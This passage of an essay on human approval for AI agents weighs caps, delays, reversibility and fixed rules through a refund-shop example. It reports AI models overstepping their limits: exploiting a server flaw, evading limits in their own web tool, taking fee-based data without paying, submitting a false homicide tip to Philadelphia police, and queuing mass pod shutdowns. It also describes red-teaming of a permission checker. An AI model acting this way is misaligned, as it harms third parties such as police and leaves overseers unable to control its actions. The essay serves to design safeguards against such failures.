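The attackers had also tuned their texts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test. Even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the newer Claude models, so the test provides little evidence of what the checker added.

In a more realistic exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, showed Anthropic some attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the checker. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A patient attacker would concentrate on the attacks that still worked.

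The shop can make retrying less profitable with a fixed rule that locks an order after one refusal. The clerk then calls the customer on the number in the shop's records. The call adds information that rereading the fraudster's message for the sixth time would not, because the fraudster probably doesn't control that phone.

### When nobody can judge in time

Sometimes a person could judge an action, but not before it has to run. The shop then has several alternatives to a hurried approval:

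- **Withhold the power.** This suits actions that the agent rarely needs. Staff have to do the work themselves when it comes up.
- **Make the action reversible.** The shop could hide a deleted order for 30 days before erasing it, or make goodwill payments in store credit that it can cancel until the customer spends it. If staff notice 60% of the mistakes in time, the expected loss falls by 60%. An email with a customer's private details can't be taken back.
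- **Delay the effect.** If the warehouse scans returned parcels within two days, a two-day hold lets software compare each refund with the scan. A hold is useless if no new fact arrives during it and nobody is looking.
- **Cap it.** A cap works for harm that adds up, such as money paid out. It doesn't help if one action does all the damage.
- **Require two approvals.** Two clerks who each catch 80% of errors independently would together catch 96%. Two people as careless as Anthropic's testers would catch about 25%, at twice the cost.

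The shop should hold a refund for two days only if it would otherwise let the refund go through immediately. This is how the hold differs from treating silence as approval, though the two may look alike.

Caps can also catch mistakes that people would struggle to judge quickly. In a third incident at Anthropic, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The permission checker flagged the commands, but a fixed limit on how many pods one command can affect would have stopped the shutdown without any judgement about intent.

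In an emergency, the shop can let the agent pause operations but not restart them. If the agent finds signs of fraud at three in the morning, it could stop all payouts until the clerk arrives at nine. A false alarm would delay a few refunds by several hours. Closing the suspected customers' accounts would do more harm if the agent was wrong, and it can wait for the clerk.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

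Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes real cases in which some of these safeguards were missing. Claude models exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

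In the best-documented case, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented sighting through the tip form. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

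Anthropic found the fake murder tip on September 28, 72 days after its AI model sent it, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to the police site's spam, the only safeguard that worked at the time, and never reached the unit that vets tips.

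A confidence threshold would probably not have helped. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content for its task, so there was little reason for its confidence to be low. A volume cap would not have helped either, because even one false tip is too many. A person who saw the request might well have refused it, since a false tip to the police is easy to recognize, but people automate tests on random webpages so that they don't have to read every step. Being able to retract the tip would have helped little for the first 72 days, because nobody knew there was anything to retract.

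The best safeguard here is a fixed rule at the enforcement point that blocks all form submissions on live websites. The test could still have used saved copies of pages, where submitted forms don't reach anyone. Even a careful reviewer at Anthropic could not have authorized this action, because no reviewer there had the right to approve a false report to the police.

An extra line in the instructions might have prevented the tip, but instructions can fail too. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website even though it had been instructed to stop before submission. Blocking submissions outside the model would have stopped both.

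A person could have contributed more in another case, where Claude Mythos 5 was working on a researcher's statistics project and obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee. The agent should have stopped and asked, because it was up to the researcher, or whoever controlled the budget, to decide whether the data was worth the fee.

Anthropic has since built tooling that blocked every case it described, which is encouraging, but the company already knew those cases when it ran the test. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents or transcripts, or the share of runs affected, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its report. Anthropic's review of transcripts began in July and is still going on. The company has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations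 until it has confirmed that its monitoring works.

The tip also shows the value of reviewing logs promptly. A weekly list of every form a model had submitted to a government site would have given staff a chance to find the tip within seven days. Reviewing the list takes a person some time but doesn't delay the agent.

### Someone to answer for the decision

A person can be responsible for a decision without approving it in advance, although people often defend human approval by saying that someone must be responsible. The shop's manager is responsible for refunds that clerks pay without asking, because the manager sets their limits and can change them or stop the payments. A person can be responsible for an agent's actions in the same way. A clerk who approves hundreds of refunds a day at a glance has much less control than the manager, and would be a poor choice of person to hold responsible.

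European law mostly follows this pattern. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to approve every output.

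Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is an exception. The law requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses can be exempt.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for its rules on most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. Ordinary refund handling isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 14 would not bind the shop on either date.

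Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is closer to the shop's situation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

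A company may still fall under this rule if a person approves the system's decisions only as a formality. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A shop whose clerk confirms everything the agent recommends could face a similar argument.

Refusing a $60 refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22, though it might count as a legal effect if the law entitles the customer to the money. Banning a customer for suspected fraud is more likely to fall under the article. Even if the agent made either decision alone, the shop should have someone with the authority to reopen the case and change the result.

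In an interview with Zorz (2026), *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be accountable for the outcome. He says the head of security should be responsible for the limits on what the agent can reach and for how quickly staff can stop it. He adds that Britain's senior managers regime and the Australian regulator APRA expect financial firms to name a person accountable for AI outcomes.

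### What companies do now

Zorz also reports an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 70% said their organisations let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 21% work at organisations that have dropped some human approvals and lack a complete record of what their agents do. Those organisations would struggle to measure an error rate or find a case like the Philadelphia tip.

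Roughly three in ten respondents would let an agent change a live production environment without anyone checking its work, although Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes changes like these. Explicitly defining what an agent may do was the least common of the respondents' main controls, chosen by only a quarter.

Illumio sells software that limits which systems can reach one another, so its executive has a commercial interest in advising companies to define access more tightly. The advice is still sound, because an allowlist outside the agent works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

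Many companies already seem to sort agents' actions by risk. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 53% of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and have people review riskier ones. Another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% run agents fully autonomously. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require human approval and only 11% block the action automatically.

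It makes sense for an agent to ask a person if its scope is unclear and that person has the authority to widen it. If a written rule already forbids the action, asking only gives a tired reviewer the chance to approve it without checking.

### Approval as the default

The best argument for making human approval the default is that a company usually doesn't know how often a new agent will make mistakes or which of the company's rules were never written down. Requiring approval for each action limits the damage while the company learns both, as in the first stage of the shop's schedule. It also leaves a record of who approved what.

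The case against human review is mostly about the volume of actions. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that enterprises will soon run thousands of agents. If 1,000 agents each proposed 20 actions a day, a company would have 20,000 actions to review. At 33 seconds each, the time people took with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, this would take 23 people working eight hours a day, and they probably couldn't stay attentive for that long.

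People also turn off the default prompts when they find them annoying. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission checks switched off, and that about 48% of active command-line users have written rules that let almost any command run without a prompt. Anthropic has an interest in fewer prompts because it sells agents that work for hours on their own, but these figures come from records of what users did and don't depend on its test of human reviewers.

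On this evidence, approving every action is a reasonable way to start and a poor way to continue.

The final table applies this to the refund agent at the last stage of the schedule. It uses the invented error rates from earlier, 0.2% for simple returns and 6% for partial ones, and a review that costs $2 and catches four errors in five.

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order or a delivery record | Run | A lookup changes nothing, and a daily limit on records prevents bulk copying. |
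| Send a standard status email to the address on file | Run | The text and the recipient are fixed, so there is little to get wrong. |
| Refund a simple return of up to $400 to the original card | Run | A review would pay only above $1,250. The clerk still samples one in ten. |
| Refund a partial return of up to $400 | Check automatically | Software can compare the refund with the warehouse scan. Without a scan, a clerk's review pays above about $42. |
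| Refund up to $400 for damage shown in a photo | Check automatically | A second model can examine the photo, and a limit on claims per customer makes retrying less profitable. |
| Choose between a refund and a replacement | Ask the customer | Only the customer knows which they want. |
| Refund a parcel when the customer and the courier disagree | Ask the clerk | The clerk can phone the courier and learn something that no system holds. |
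| Make a goodwill payment | Ask the manager | No rule settles who should get one, and the manager answers for the money. |
| Refund more than $400 | Ask the clerk | The cap limits the worst case. On a $4,000 simple return, a $2 review prevents an expected loss of $6.40. |
| Close an account for suspected fraud | Ask the manager | A mistake could seriously harm the customer, and the agent can pause payouts in the meantime. |
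| Pay an account named only in a message | Never allow | A fraudster can write the message and keep trying until a reviewer slips. |
| Delete order records permanently | Never allow | No feasible test could show that this is safe, and a reviewer who misses one error in five would not make it so. |
| Change its own limits or edit a return record | Never allow | The other safeguards depend on them. |
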